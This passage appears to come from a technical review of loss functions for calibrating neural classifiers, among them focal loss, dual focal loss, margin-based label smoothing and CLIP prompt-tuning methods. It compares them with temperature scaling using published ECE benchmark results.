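$$\hat p_k = \frac{q_k / r(q_k)}{\sum_j q_j / r(q_j)}$$

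Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding this map as a final layer and training with the proper loss. After training, users read the probabilities from before the map. If training reached the optimum, the mapped probabilities would be calibrated on the training distribution, so the unmapped ones would be underconfident there. On new data, overconfidence from memorisation counteracts this underconfidence.

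With two classes, the map is almost the same as temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull prove that it always lies between two temperatures:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\gamma+1-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\gamma+1)}$$

For γ = 3, these values are 0.25 and 0.30. The closest single temperature is given by $1/T \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$, and it produces probabilities that differ from the map's by less than 0.001.

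One temperature can therefore undo focal loss's bias almost completely in the two-class case. With γ = 3, true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to predictions of 0.56 and 0.65, and a temperature of about 0.28 restores both. No single temperature could do this for the probability-gap penalty.

With more than two classes, a temperature matches the map less closely. For outputs of 0.947 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.006 for fox, and γ = 3, the map widens the logit gap between cat and dog from 3 to 10.6 but narrows the gap between dog and fox from 2 to 1.8. A temperature would multiply both gaps by the same number. Focal loss thus compresses the top class's lead much more than the gaps between the other classes. With three classes and large γ, the probabilities from the closest temperature differ from the map's by up to 8 percentage points.

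Komisarenko and Kull use these temperatures to explain why focal loss often gives good calibration. Networks trained with the NLL typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, and the map acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 at common values of γ, so the product of the two is about 1. The estimate is rough and assumes that both losses lead to the same amount of overfitting. Their own NLL networks needed a temperature of only 1.4 to 1.7, which would make the product less than 1 and the focal networks slightly underconfident, as they were at γ = 3.

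### Focal temperature scaling

The map and temperature scaling differ when there are many classes, so combining them gives a more flexible post-hoc method. Focal temperature scaling divides the logits by T, applies softmax, and then applies the map with its own γ. This γ can differ from the one used in training, and the method can also be applied to networks trained without focal loss. With a negative γ, the map lowers confidence.

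Komisarenko and Kull searched a grid for the pair with the lowest validation ECE. For networks trained with the NLL, switching from ordinary temperature scaling to the new method reduced ECE from 3.0 to 2.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, from 1.0 to 0.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over five runs. Accuracy did not change, because the method preserves the order of the classes.

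When they chose the pair by NLL, test NLL hardly changed, going from 0.88 to 0.86, from 0.16 to 0.17 and from 2.21 to 2.19. The improvement is therefore mostly in ECE, the metric that the search minimised.

### Dual focal loss

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) argue that focal loss cannot distinguish over- from underconfidence because its weight uses only the true class's probability. A true-class probability of 0.5 gets the same weight whether one rival has 0.49 or the other classes share the rest equally. Their dual focal loss adds the rival's probability to the weight:

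$$L_{\text{DFL}} = -(1-p_y+p_j)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y, \qquad p_j = \max\{p_i : p_i < p_y\}$$

With γ = 3, ten classes, and a probability of 0.5 on the true class, the weight is 0.97 if the rival has probability 0.49, and 0.17 if the nine other classes share the remaining 0.5 equally. Focal loss gives a weight of 0.125 in both cases.

If the network is right, the rival is the runner-up and the weight is $(1-g)^\gamma$, where $g$ is the probability gap. The gradient then has two terms:

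$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DFL}}}{\partial z_k} = (1-g)^{\gamma}\,(p_k-y_k) \;-\; \gamma\,(1-g)^{\gamma-1}\,(-\log p_y)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}$$

The first term is the NLL gradient multiplied by the weight. The second term is the gradient of the probability-gap penalty with its sign reversed, so it rewards a wider gap. This reward shrinks as the gap approaches 1.

The next table shows how fast each loss widens the logit gap between cat and dog, per unit of step size, when the photograph shows a cat and γ = 3.

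| Logits | NLL | Focal | Dual focal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.38 | 2.63 |
| (6, 3, 1) | 0.10 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 |

In both rows, dual focal loss widens the gap about seven times as fast as focal loss. It widens the gap almost three times as fast as the NLL when the classes are nearly tied, but only about 1/250 as fast once the cat has a clear lead. So it restrains the gap relative to the NLL only after the true class is well ahead.

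Measurements on trained networks fit this. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with their loss and found that its largest logits were between those of networks trained with focal loss and with the NLL. The rival class's probability was typically lower than with focal loss and higher than with the NLL.

### The underconfidence argument

Tao and colleagues also analyse the prediction that minimises the expected loss when the true probabilities are known. They conclude that, compared with focal loss, the range of predictions certain to be underconfident is smaller and the range of overconfident ones is about the same. Their argument treats the rival class's probability as constant, although it changes with the prediction during training.

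With two classes, the optimum can be calculated without that simplification. This table uses γ = 3. Its last column gives the logit gap on a memorised label after the same number of steps, assuming the logits can move freely.

| Loss | True 0.55 | True 0.7 | True 0.9 | Gap on a memorised label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 12 |
| Focal | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| Dual focal | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 4.2 |

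Dual focal loss is less underconfident than focal loss when the more likely class has a true probability of 0.7 or 0.9, as Tao and colleagues intended. But it is overconfident when that probability is 0.55. Even when the two classes are equally likely, the loss is lowest when the model assigns one of them a probability of 0.64.

### The rival when the network is wrong

The odd result near 0.5 occurs because the loss defines the rival as the most probable class ranked below the true one. When the network is wrong, the rival is therefore not the class it predicted. If the photograph with logits (6, 3, 1) shows a dog, the rival is the fox, and the weight is 0.88, close to focal loss's 0.87. Using the cat as the rival would give a weight of 6.9.

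The weight therefore jumps when the true class becomes the most probable class. Suppose there are ten classes, the top two have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48, and the other eight share the remaining 0.03. With γ = 3, the weight is 0.97 if the true class is first and 0.14 if it is second, although the two predictions are almost equally uncertain.

This jump is already in the published formula, which excludes any class scored above the true one. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues describe it as a fault in the released code, which they say ignores the strongest rival when the network is wrong. They are right that misclassified examples therefore get less weight than they would if the winning class were treated as the rival.

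### Does the rival need to be the runner-up?

Tao and colleagues tested other choices of rival class with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using one random seed. "Below" here means less probable than the true class.

| Added to the focal weight | ECE (%) | Adaptive ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (focal loss) | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| A constant 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| A constant 0.2 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| Second class below | 1.12 | 1.46 |
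| Third class below | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Mean of the first three below | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all classes below | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| First class below (dual focal loss) | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Using the first class below gives the lowest ECE, but using the mean of all the classes below gives the lowest adaptive ECE. Differences this small could be due to chance. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ECE of 1.00 per cent for dual focal loss over three seeds with the same network and dataset.

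The result for the mean of all classes raises a doubt about the explanation. When the network is right, the nine other classes have an average probability of $(1-p_y)/9$, so the weight is focal loss's weight times a constant. That weight is the same whether the remaining probability is mostly on one close rival or spread evenly, yet this version did about as well. The benefit may come from giving right answers more weight relative to wrong ones, or from the exponent, since the focal baseline used γ = 3 for most examples, while Lin and colleagues give 5 as the value reported for dual focal loss.

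Another approach, AdaFocal, published in 2022, adjusts γ during training according to whether the network is over- or underconfident on validation data. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, Tao and colleagues report an ECE of 1.4 per cent with AdaFocal, 2.9 with dual focal loss and 8.6 with focal loss. Combining AdaFocal with dual focal loss gave 1.1. However, Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's published ECE, even after contacting its authors.

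### Weighting the gradient instead of the loss

Lin and colleagues agree that uncertain examples should get more weight, but they object to how focal loss applies it. Its gradient factor $r$ is larger for moderately hard examples than for the ones the network gets most wrong. At γ = 3, for example, $r$ rises from 1 at a true-class probability of 0 to about 1.29 near 0.09, then falls.

They solve this by treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so that it multiplies the NLL gradient directly. They also replace the weight with a generalised Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all classes. In a simulation with five clusters of points and known true probabilities, this score had a correlation of 0.66 with the true error, compared with 0.64 for the dual focal weight and 0.55 for the focal weight.

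Lin and colleagues tested the change with three different weights, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and averaging over three seeds.

| Weight | ECE, weight on loss (%) | ECE, weight on gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| Dual focal | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.74 |

In dual focal loss, treating the weight as a constant removes the gradient term that rewards a wider gap. This did not worsen ECE, so the reweighting alone was enough in this test.

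Lin and colleagues also present a proof that their loss is lowest at the true probabilities. But the proof uses a weight that is the same for every label, while the weight in training depends on the example's label. With two classes and the ordinary Brier score as the weight, the average gradient is zero when

$$q\,(1-p)^3 = (1-q)\,p^3$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the prediction. The predicted logit is then exactly one third of the true one, as if the network had been scaled with T = 3. A true probability of 0.9 leads to a prediction of 0.68.

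So this loss, like focal loss, offsets overconfidence with a bias in the opposite direction, and the strength of that bias has to suit the dataset. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 2.8 per cent with an exponent of 3, 1.1 per cent with 4, 2.8 per cent with 5 and 9.3 per cent with 8.

### The argument from selective classification

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues arrive at nearly the opposite weighting. They start from selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. If a score perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system could lower its ECE by setting confidence to 1 on the right answers and spreading probability evenly across the classes on the wrong ones.

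A standard measure of selective classification averages the loss on accepted answers over all thresholds. Confident examples are accepted at more thresholds, so they count more. An example's weight is $-\log(1-G)$, where $G$ is the fraction of examples whose confidence is no higher than its own. This weighting resembles inverse focal loss, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021 with the weight $(1+p_y)^\gamma$.

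The new loss keeps these weights up to a cutoff, above which every example has the same weight. With the cutoff at the 75th percentile of confidence, the relative weights are 0.11 for an example at the 10th percentile, 0.69 at the median and 1.39 in the top quarter. The formula therefore gives the least certain examples the least weight, although the paper describes the loss as focusing on uncertain examples. Giving them less weight may help because a network can fit ambiguous or mislabelled photographs only by memorising them.

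In tests with three seeds on ten combinations of network and dataset, ECE was always higher with plain inverse focal loss than with the NLL, and always lower with the new loss. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE was 7.2 per cent with the NLL, 4.5 with focal loss, 10.7 with inverse focal loss and 2.4 with the new loss. On CIFAR-10, the new loss reduced the same network's ECE from 3.0 to 1.7 per cent but also lowered its accuracy from 94.5 to 92.5 per cent.

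Zhou, Gruber and colleagues used three scores to rank examples, including the probability gap. Ordinary confidence gave a lower ECE than the gap on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, so the gap had no general advantage here.

### A bound on ECE that falls as the margin grows

The April 2026 paper by Morosini and colleagues seems to support wider gaps more directly. The upper half of their bound on training ECE also holds for any model and any data distribution:

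$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

where $m$ is now the true class's margin over its strongest rival, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. Large margins make the right side small.

The proof has three steps:

1. ECE cannot exceed the average difference between confidence and correctness on individual predictions, where correctness is 1 or 0. Binning can only make some of these differences cancel.
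2. Each difference is at most $1-p_y$. The two are equal if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the confidence is part of the probability outside the true class.
3. By the softmax formula, $1-p_y$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$.

The bound is very loose when the classes are uncertain. For the earlier batch of near-identical photographs, where logits of (6, 3, 1) are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is zero but the bound is 388 per cent. The bound is at least 100 per cent for every perfectly calibrated model that gives no class a probability of zero. It guarantees a low ECE only when the model is confident and right on nearly every example.

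This is consistent with a cap on the top-two gap, because the gap equals the margin only when the prediction is right. If the model predicts cat with a gap of 3 but the photograph shows a dog, the margin is −3, and doubling the logits raises $e^{-m}$ from 20 to 403. If the photograph does show a cat, doubling the logits lowers $e^{-m}$ only from 0.05 to 0.002. Widening every gap can therefore increase the bound. Morosini and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why test ECE can rise while the top class's lead grows.

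When a model makes some mistakes, minimising the bound would limit the gap. Suppose a two-class model is right 95 per cent of the time and has the same gap on every input. A gap of 2.94 would make it calibrated, but the bound is lowest at half that, 1.47. When the predictions are right, capping the gap raises the bound only slightly. With ten classes, a margin of 6 adds at most 2.2 percentage points.

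Morosini and colleagues warn against simply maximising margins on the training set, since a large margin may collapse when the image changes slightly. Their training objective, CalMO, adds two terms to the NLL. One penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a copy altered slightly to increase the loss. The other penalises margins that change steeply with the input.

With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, CalMO reduced ECE for all four optimisers tested, and accuracy did not fall with any of them. ECE fell from 6.5 to 1.9 per cent with Muon, but only from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent with SAM, which already favours flat regions of the loss. The runs were short, and the best accuracy was 85 per cent. Both terms also regularise the network generally, so the results don't show that larger margins caused the improvement.

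### Raising small margins in prompt tuning

The case for rewarding a wider gap is clearest for models that start out underconfident. CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task without changing its weights. It uses a small number of labelled images to learn a few tokens that are placed before the class names. Researchers then test the model on the classes it was tuned on (base classes) and on other classes (novel classes).

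Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, find that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones. They add a term that rewards a high average margin in each batch and penalises its variance:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\bar m + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_1,\dots,m_B)$$

Differentiating this term shows that it raises every margin below $\bar m + \alpha/(2\beta)$ and lowers every margin above that value. It can therefore raise margins that are too small, unlike the capped penalty of margin-based label smoothing. In experiments with MaPLe, a method that tunes both text and image prompts, the margin term gave the highest median margin, about 5. Margin-based label smoothing reduced the largest margins but did not raise the small ones.

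Sharifdeen and colleagues use a second term to keep the mean and spread of the tuned class embeddings (the vectors representing the class descriptions) close to those of the original CLIP. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over 11 datasets, for MaPLe and for CoOp, which tunes only text prompts. The MaPLe averages for base classes exclude ImageNet.

| Method | CoOp, base | CoOp, novel | MaPLe, base | MaPLe, novel |
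|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 6.35 | 12.45 | 3.19 | 5.76 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 9.04 | 9.66 | 8.36 | 9.30 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 | 2.89 | 7.28 |
| Margin and embedding terms | 2.93 | 4.79 | 2.78 | 4.23 |

Margin-based label smoothing made calibration worse on base classes, as expected from a loss that narrows gaps in an underconfident model. The new method did better, but it barely beat temperature scaling on base classes. Its main advantage was on novel classes.

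That advantage seems to come from the embedding term. Sharifdeen and colleagues note that rewarding the margin can increase overconfidence on novel classes, because it widens the wrong class's lead when the prediction is wrong. They also tested the margin term alone with MaPLe on the novel classes of ten datasets. The paper reports an average ECE of 5.09 per cent, but the ten results it lists average 6.15 per cent, the same as without calibration. With both terms, the average was 4.48 per cent.

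Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, published in October, work with the angles between class embeddings instead. CLIP's logits are cosine similarities multiplied by a constant τ, so the angle $\theta$ between two class embeddings limits the logit gap between those classes:

$$|z_j - z_k| \le 2\tau\sin(\theta/2)$$

If tuning moves the embeddings of two classes too close together, no image can produce a large logit gap between them, which would cause underconfidence. With τ = 100, CLIP's usual value, an angle of 2 degrees between the embeddings limits the gap to 3.5. At 20 degrees the limit is about 35, so the limit matters only for classes whose embeddings are very close.

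M-PFT adds one term that separates each class embedding from its nearest neighbour, and another that keeps each embedding close to its position in the original CLIP. The separation term allows larger gaps without rewarding them on any particular image, so it does not directly increase the gap when the top class is wrong. Across nine prompt-tuning methods and 15 datasets, Ahamed and colleagues report lower average calibration error on novel classes and competitive results on base classes. They describe the correlation between angular separation and ECE across datasets as weak for base classes, whose underconfidence the separation term is meant to correct.

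## Do these losses beat temperature scaling on standard benchmarks?

A calibration loss requires a new training run, while fitting a temperature to an existing network takes seconds. The natural test therefore compares a network trained with the loss, without further correction, to a network trained with the NLL and then temperature-scaled. Many papers instead highlight the comparison with an uncorrected NLL network, which is much easier to beat.

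Most calibration losses do not beat temperature scaling on standard benchmarks. Margin-based label smoothing and dual focal loss usually do in the papers that introduced them, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline network trained with negative log-likelihood (NLL) and on how its temperature was chosen.

### Margin-based label smoothing

Liu and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison for six combinations of dataset and network. CUB-200 is a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The accuracy listed for NLL is the same with and without temperature scaling.

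| Dataset | Network | ECE, NLL (%) | ECE, NLL with temperature scaling (%) | ECE, margin loss (%) | Accuracy, NLL and margin loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 2.34 | 1.16 | 93.2, 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 2.51 | 1.38 | 93.3, 95.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 65.0, 64.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 2.01 | 1.62 | 65.6, 65.8 |
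| CUB-200 | ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 73.1, 74.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional | 22.75 | 3.01 | 5.40 | 67.0, 67.9 |

The margin loss wins on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and loses on CUB-200 and 20 Newsgroups. According to the paper's text, it wins in every case, but the paper's table contradicts this. The temperature-scaled results appear only in the preprint's appendix, though the results without temperature scaling match those in the published version. Neither version reports the number of runs, so the 0.22-point difference for the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet could easily be due to chance.

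The margin loss's large win on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline. The NLL networks in that comparison are about two points less accurate than those trained with the margin loss. Tao and colleagues report an NLL-trained ResNet-50 with 95.1 per cent accuracy on the same dataset and an ECE of 1.35 per cent after temperature scaling. The margin loss's ECE would be only 0.19 points lower than that network's.

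The choice of metric also matters, because the margin loss might lose to temperature scaling on adaptive ECE. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an adaptive ECE of 3.18 per cent for the ResNet-50 trained with the margin loss, almost three times its ordinary ECE. They give no adaptive ECE for the temperature-scaled NLL network, but *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 per cent for a temperature-scaled ResNet-50.

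The cap on confidence, about 0.978 on CIFAR-10, is a likely reason the two metrics differ. The cap makes the network slightly underconfident on the easiest photographs, but the network may still be overconfident on somewhat harder ones. Ordinary ECE puts both groups in its top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, and their errors cancel. Adaptive ECE divides the same photographs among many bins, so the errors cancel less. On Tiny-ImageNet, where few predictions are that confident, the two metrics nearly agree.

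The cap may also explain the poor result on 20 Newsgroups. With 20 classes and a margin of 6, confidence can reach 0.955, but the network is right only 68 per cent of the time. On CUB-200, Liu and colleagues had no validation set and reused the margin they had chosen for Tiny-ImageNet. A margin chosen for CUB-200 might have done better. It is also unclear which images were used to fit the temperature for that dataset. If they were test images, the figure of 2.00 is too favourable, but only slightly, because one parameter can hardly overfit 5,794 images.

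The older losses in the same experiments do worse. Label smoothing and two versions of focal loss have a higher ECE than the temperature-scaled NLL network in all six combinations. The smallest difference is for label smoothing with the ResNet-101 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has an ECE of 2.20 per cent, against 2.01 for the temperature-scaled network.

For image segmentation, Liu and colleagues tested the margin loss on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes and a background class. With a ResNet-34 inside the segmentation network, the loss lowered ECE from 8.94 to 7.93 per cent and raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 68.8 to 70.2 per cent. With a ResNet-50, ECE fell only from 8.26 to 7.94 per cent. Focal loss raised ECE above 11 per cent in both cases. The comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline, but the margin loss's relative reductions of 11 and 4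 per cent are small compared with those from temperature scaling, which at least halved the ECE of every NLL network in the table above.

### Dual focal loss

Tao and colleagues report a stronger result. Models trained with dual focal loss, without correction, had a lower ECE than temperature-scaled models trained with NLL in all ten combinations of dataset and network.

| Dataset | Network | ECE, NLL with temperature scaling (%) | ECE, focal with temperature scaling (%) | ECE, dual focal (%) | Accuracy, NLL and dual focal (%) |
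|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 3.42 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 76.7, 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 4.43 | 4.12 | 2.90 | 77.3, 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 2.88 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 79.3, 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 4.27 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 75.5, 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 95.1, 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 95.1, 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 96.1, 96.0 |
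| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.57 | 95.0, 94.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5.48 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 50.2, 51.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional | 2.39 | 2.19 | 1.79 | 73.3, 71.3 |

Ordinary focal loss with temperature scaling does better than dual focal loss for the Wide ResNet and the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Dual focal loss raises accuracy by up to two points on CIFAR-100, but lowers it by up to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by two points on 20 Newsgroups.

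All these results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences mean little. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, dual focal loss leads by 0.11 points, but Guo, Tao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.20 points over five runs for the temperature-scaled NLL version of that network. The 0.46 per cent for the ResNet-50 also looks lucky, since Lin and colleagues found an average of 1.00 per cent over three seeds. Using their average would shrink the lead over temperature scaling from 0.89 to 0.35 points.

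Chance also keeps measured ECE above zero, on average, even for a perfectly calibrated network. If such a network is right on about 76 per cent of 10,000 test images, with half its predictions in the top confidence bin and the rest spread evenly over the others, its ECE will average about 0.9 per cent. With 95 per cent accuracy and nine tenths of its predictions in the top bin, the average is about 0.4 per cent. The ResNet-50 results for dual focal loss, 1.08 and 0.46 per cent, are therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated network would average on these test sets.

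The lead on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 points across four architectures, and accuracy rises slightly in each case.

Tao and colleagues also tested five other training losses on the same ten combinations. Without correction, focal loss beats the temperature-scaled NLL network in three of them, and the Brier score beats it in one. Label smoothing, MMCE and inverse focal loss never do. MMCE barely improves on the uncorrected NLL network. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, its ECE is 15.3 per cent, compared with 17.5 for uncorrected NLL and 3.4 for NLL with temperature scaling.

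### The baseline changes from paper to paper

Results for NLL with temperature scaling differ widely between papers, even for the same architecture. This table shows results for the NLL-trained ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Paper | Accuracy (%) | ECE before scaling (%) | ECE after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | 93.2 | 5.85 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tao and colleagues | 95.1 | 4.35 | 1.35 |
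| CIFAR-10 | Guo, Tao and colleagues | 95.1 | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tao and colleagues | 76.7 | 17.52 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Guo, Tao and colleagues | 76.7 | 17.53 | 5.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Liu and colleagues | 65.0 | 3.73 | 1.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Tao and colleagues | 50.2 | 15.32 | 5.48 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the two networks differ by 15 points in accuracy and by a factor of four in ECE before scaling. Because the training setups are so different, the ECEs of 1.64 per cent for the margin loss and 1.50 per cent for dual focal loss cannot be used to tell which loss is better.

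The CIFAR-100 rows are more puzzling, because they almost certainly describe the same network. Guo, Tao and colleagues used the weights that Mukhoti and colleagues released, as did Tao and colleagues for some of their results. Accuracy and ECE before scaling agree to within 0.01 points, yet ECE after scaling is 3.42 per cent in one paper and 5.61 per cent in the other.

The papers chose the temperature differently. Tao and colleagues tried values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept 2.1, which gave the lowest ECE on validation images. Guo, Tao and colleagues minimised the validation NLL, as in the original method. A temperature chosen by ECE has an advantage when ECE is also the final score.

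But the criterion may not explain the whole difference. The 5.61 is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.39 points. With fixed weights and a fixed calibration set, minimising a convex loss in one parameter should give the same answer every time. Either the calibration images changed between runs or the optimiser sometimes stopped early. The paper's adaptive ECE for this network, 5.66 per cent, has no spread, which makes the standard deviation even harder to interpret.

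Guo, Tao and colleagues also compared criteria for fitting the temperature on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, NLL gave an ECE of 2.04 per cent and a smooth version of ECE gave 2.12. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, NLL gave 3.73 and the smooth version gave 3.08. The choice of criterion changed ECE by less than 0.7 points for both models, compared with 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

Which method wins can depend on the protocol. Without correction, focal loss has an ECE of 4.5 per cent for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, while temperature scaling has 3.42 per cent under one paper's protocol and 5.61 under the other's. The ranking also reverses for the Wide ResNet, where focal loss has an ECE of 3.0 per cent and temperature scaling has 2.9 in one paper and 4.5 in the other. Dual focal loss beats temperature scaling under both protocols, but its lead for the ResNet-50 is 2.3 points under one and 4.5 under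 the other.

Choosing the temperature by validation ECE is the fairer protocol when the final score is ECE and the loss's settings were tuned on validation data, because it gives both methods the same target. Komisarenko and Kull used this protocol and got an ECE of 3.0 per cent for their own ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, close to the lower figure.

These results are also not all independent, because much of the evidence on CIFAR comes from one set of training runs. Guo, Tao and colleagues use the same released networks as Tao and colleagues for label smoothing, MMCE, the Brier score and focal loss, so the two papers' uncorrected ECEs for these losses agree to within a few hundredths of a point in most cases.

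### Focal loss on a proper score

Focal loss looks better on test NLL than on ECE. Guo, Tao and colleagues report test NLL for four architectures on each CIFAR dataset. In all eight cases, the network trained with focal loss has a lower test NLL without correction than the NLL-trained network has after their post-hoc correction, which sets a separate temperature for each input. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the test NLL is 0.88 with focal loss and 1.05 with the corrected NLL-trained network, and accuracy is nearly equal.

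That correction was designed to lower ECE, so it is not the best comparison for this score. Komisarenko and Kull fitted a single temperature by NLL to their own networks. Their test NLL was 0.88 on CIFAR-100, the same as focal loss here, and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, where focal loss has 0.18. The networks come from different training runs, but focal loss's advantage could well disappear against a temperature fitted for the same score.

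### ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch

CIFAR images are tiny, and the networks in these tests are convolutional designs from 2015 to 2017. At ICML 2026, Guo, Tao and colleagues presented a rare test at larger scale, comparing losses on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. The table combines their results for retrained networks and for temperature scaling. "Weighted gradients" in the table is the loss of Lin and colleagues.

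| Test set | Network | ECE, NLL (%) | ECE, NLL with temperature scaling (%) | ECE, weighted gradients (%) | ECE, MDCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 6.29 | 10.79 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 6.00 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-B/16 | 16.57 | 5.75 | 3.65 | 9.25 |

Neither loss is reliable across architectures. Weighted gradients beat temperature scaling for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet but left the transformer worse calibrated than plain NLL did. MDCA nearly doubled the transformer's ECE. In the same comparison, the ECE of dual focal loss differed by more than four points between settings.

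This could reflect the training as much as the losses. The paper describes a training recipe for the CIFAR networks, but it gives neither a recipe nor accuracies for the retrained ImageNet networks. Transformers are sensitive to their training recipe, and a poorly trained one could be badly calibrated under any loss. Loss settings that suit an overconfident ResNet may also be wrong for a transformer that starts out underconfident.

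On sketches, temperature scaling lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent. A temperature fitted to ordinary ImageNet photographs could hardly do that, since the network was only slightly miscalibrated on them. The temperature must have been fitted to labelled sketches, which were probably not used to train the retrained networks. The comparison therefore shows how well a single temperature corrects a known shift, not an unexpected one.

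MDCA's ECE of 1.06 per cent on sketches is impressive, but it may be a coincidence like the one that made underconfident networks look better calibrated on ImageNet-V2. Its higher ECE on photographs, 3.58 per cent, fits this explanation, although the paper does not report whether the network was over- or underconfident.

### Socrates loss and VOLTA

Two papers from April 2026 make broader claims about training losses, but neither settles the comparison with temperature scaling.

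Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an extra class called "unknown" to the network's output. For an example whose true class has probability $p_y$, the loss is

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\bigl[\,t\log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\log p_u\,\bigr]$$

where $p_u$ is the probability of "unknown". The first factor is the weight from focal loss. The target $t$ starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the network's own predictions for the true class, so it stays lower on examples that the network finds hard. The factor $\beta$ is the highest probability of any wrong class minus $p_u$, or zero if "unknown" is ahead of them all.

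Suppose the network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.03 for "unknown". Then $\beta$ is 0.04, and the second term raises the probability of "unknown" until it exceeds that of "dog". The loss therefore tends to make "unknown" the second most probable class, as Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues intend for correctly classified examples.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration than existing training-time methods on four datasets. Those methods are a modest standard, because most of them do worse than temperature scaling in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also call an ECE below 10 per cent acceptable for less critical tasks. Every temperature-scaled NLL network in the tables above meets that threshold, and the highest ECE among them is 5.75 per cent.

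Their more interesting argument concerns transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. They point out that a post-hoc correction leaves the network's weights uncalibrated. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T would store the temperature in the network, but transfer learning usually replaces the last layer, so the correction would be lost. It would take experiments to tell whether calibration from a training loss survives the transfer any better, and a user with labelled data for the new task could always fit a new temperature.

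The other paper, *VOLTA: The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Auxiliary Losses for Calibrated Deep Learning* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), presents a simplified method that keeps only an encoder, learned reference points for the classes, cross-entropy loss and temperature scaling. Over three seeds, this method had an ECE of 1.0 per cent, compared with 4.4 to 10.2 per cent for ten other methods of estimating uncertainty.

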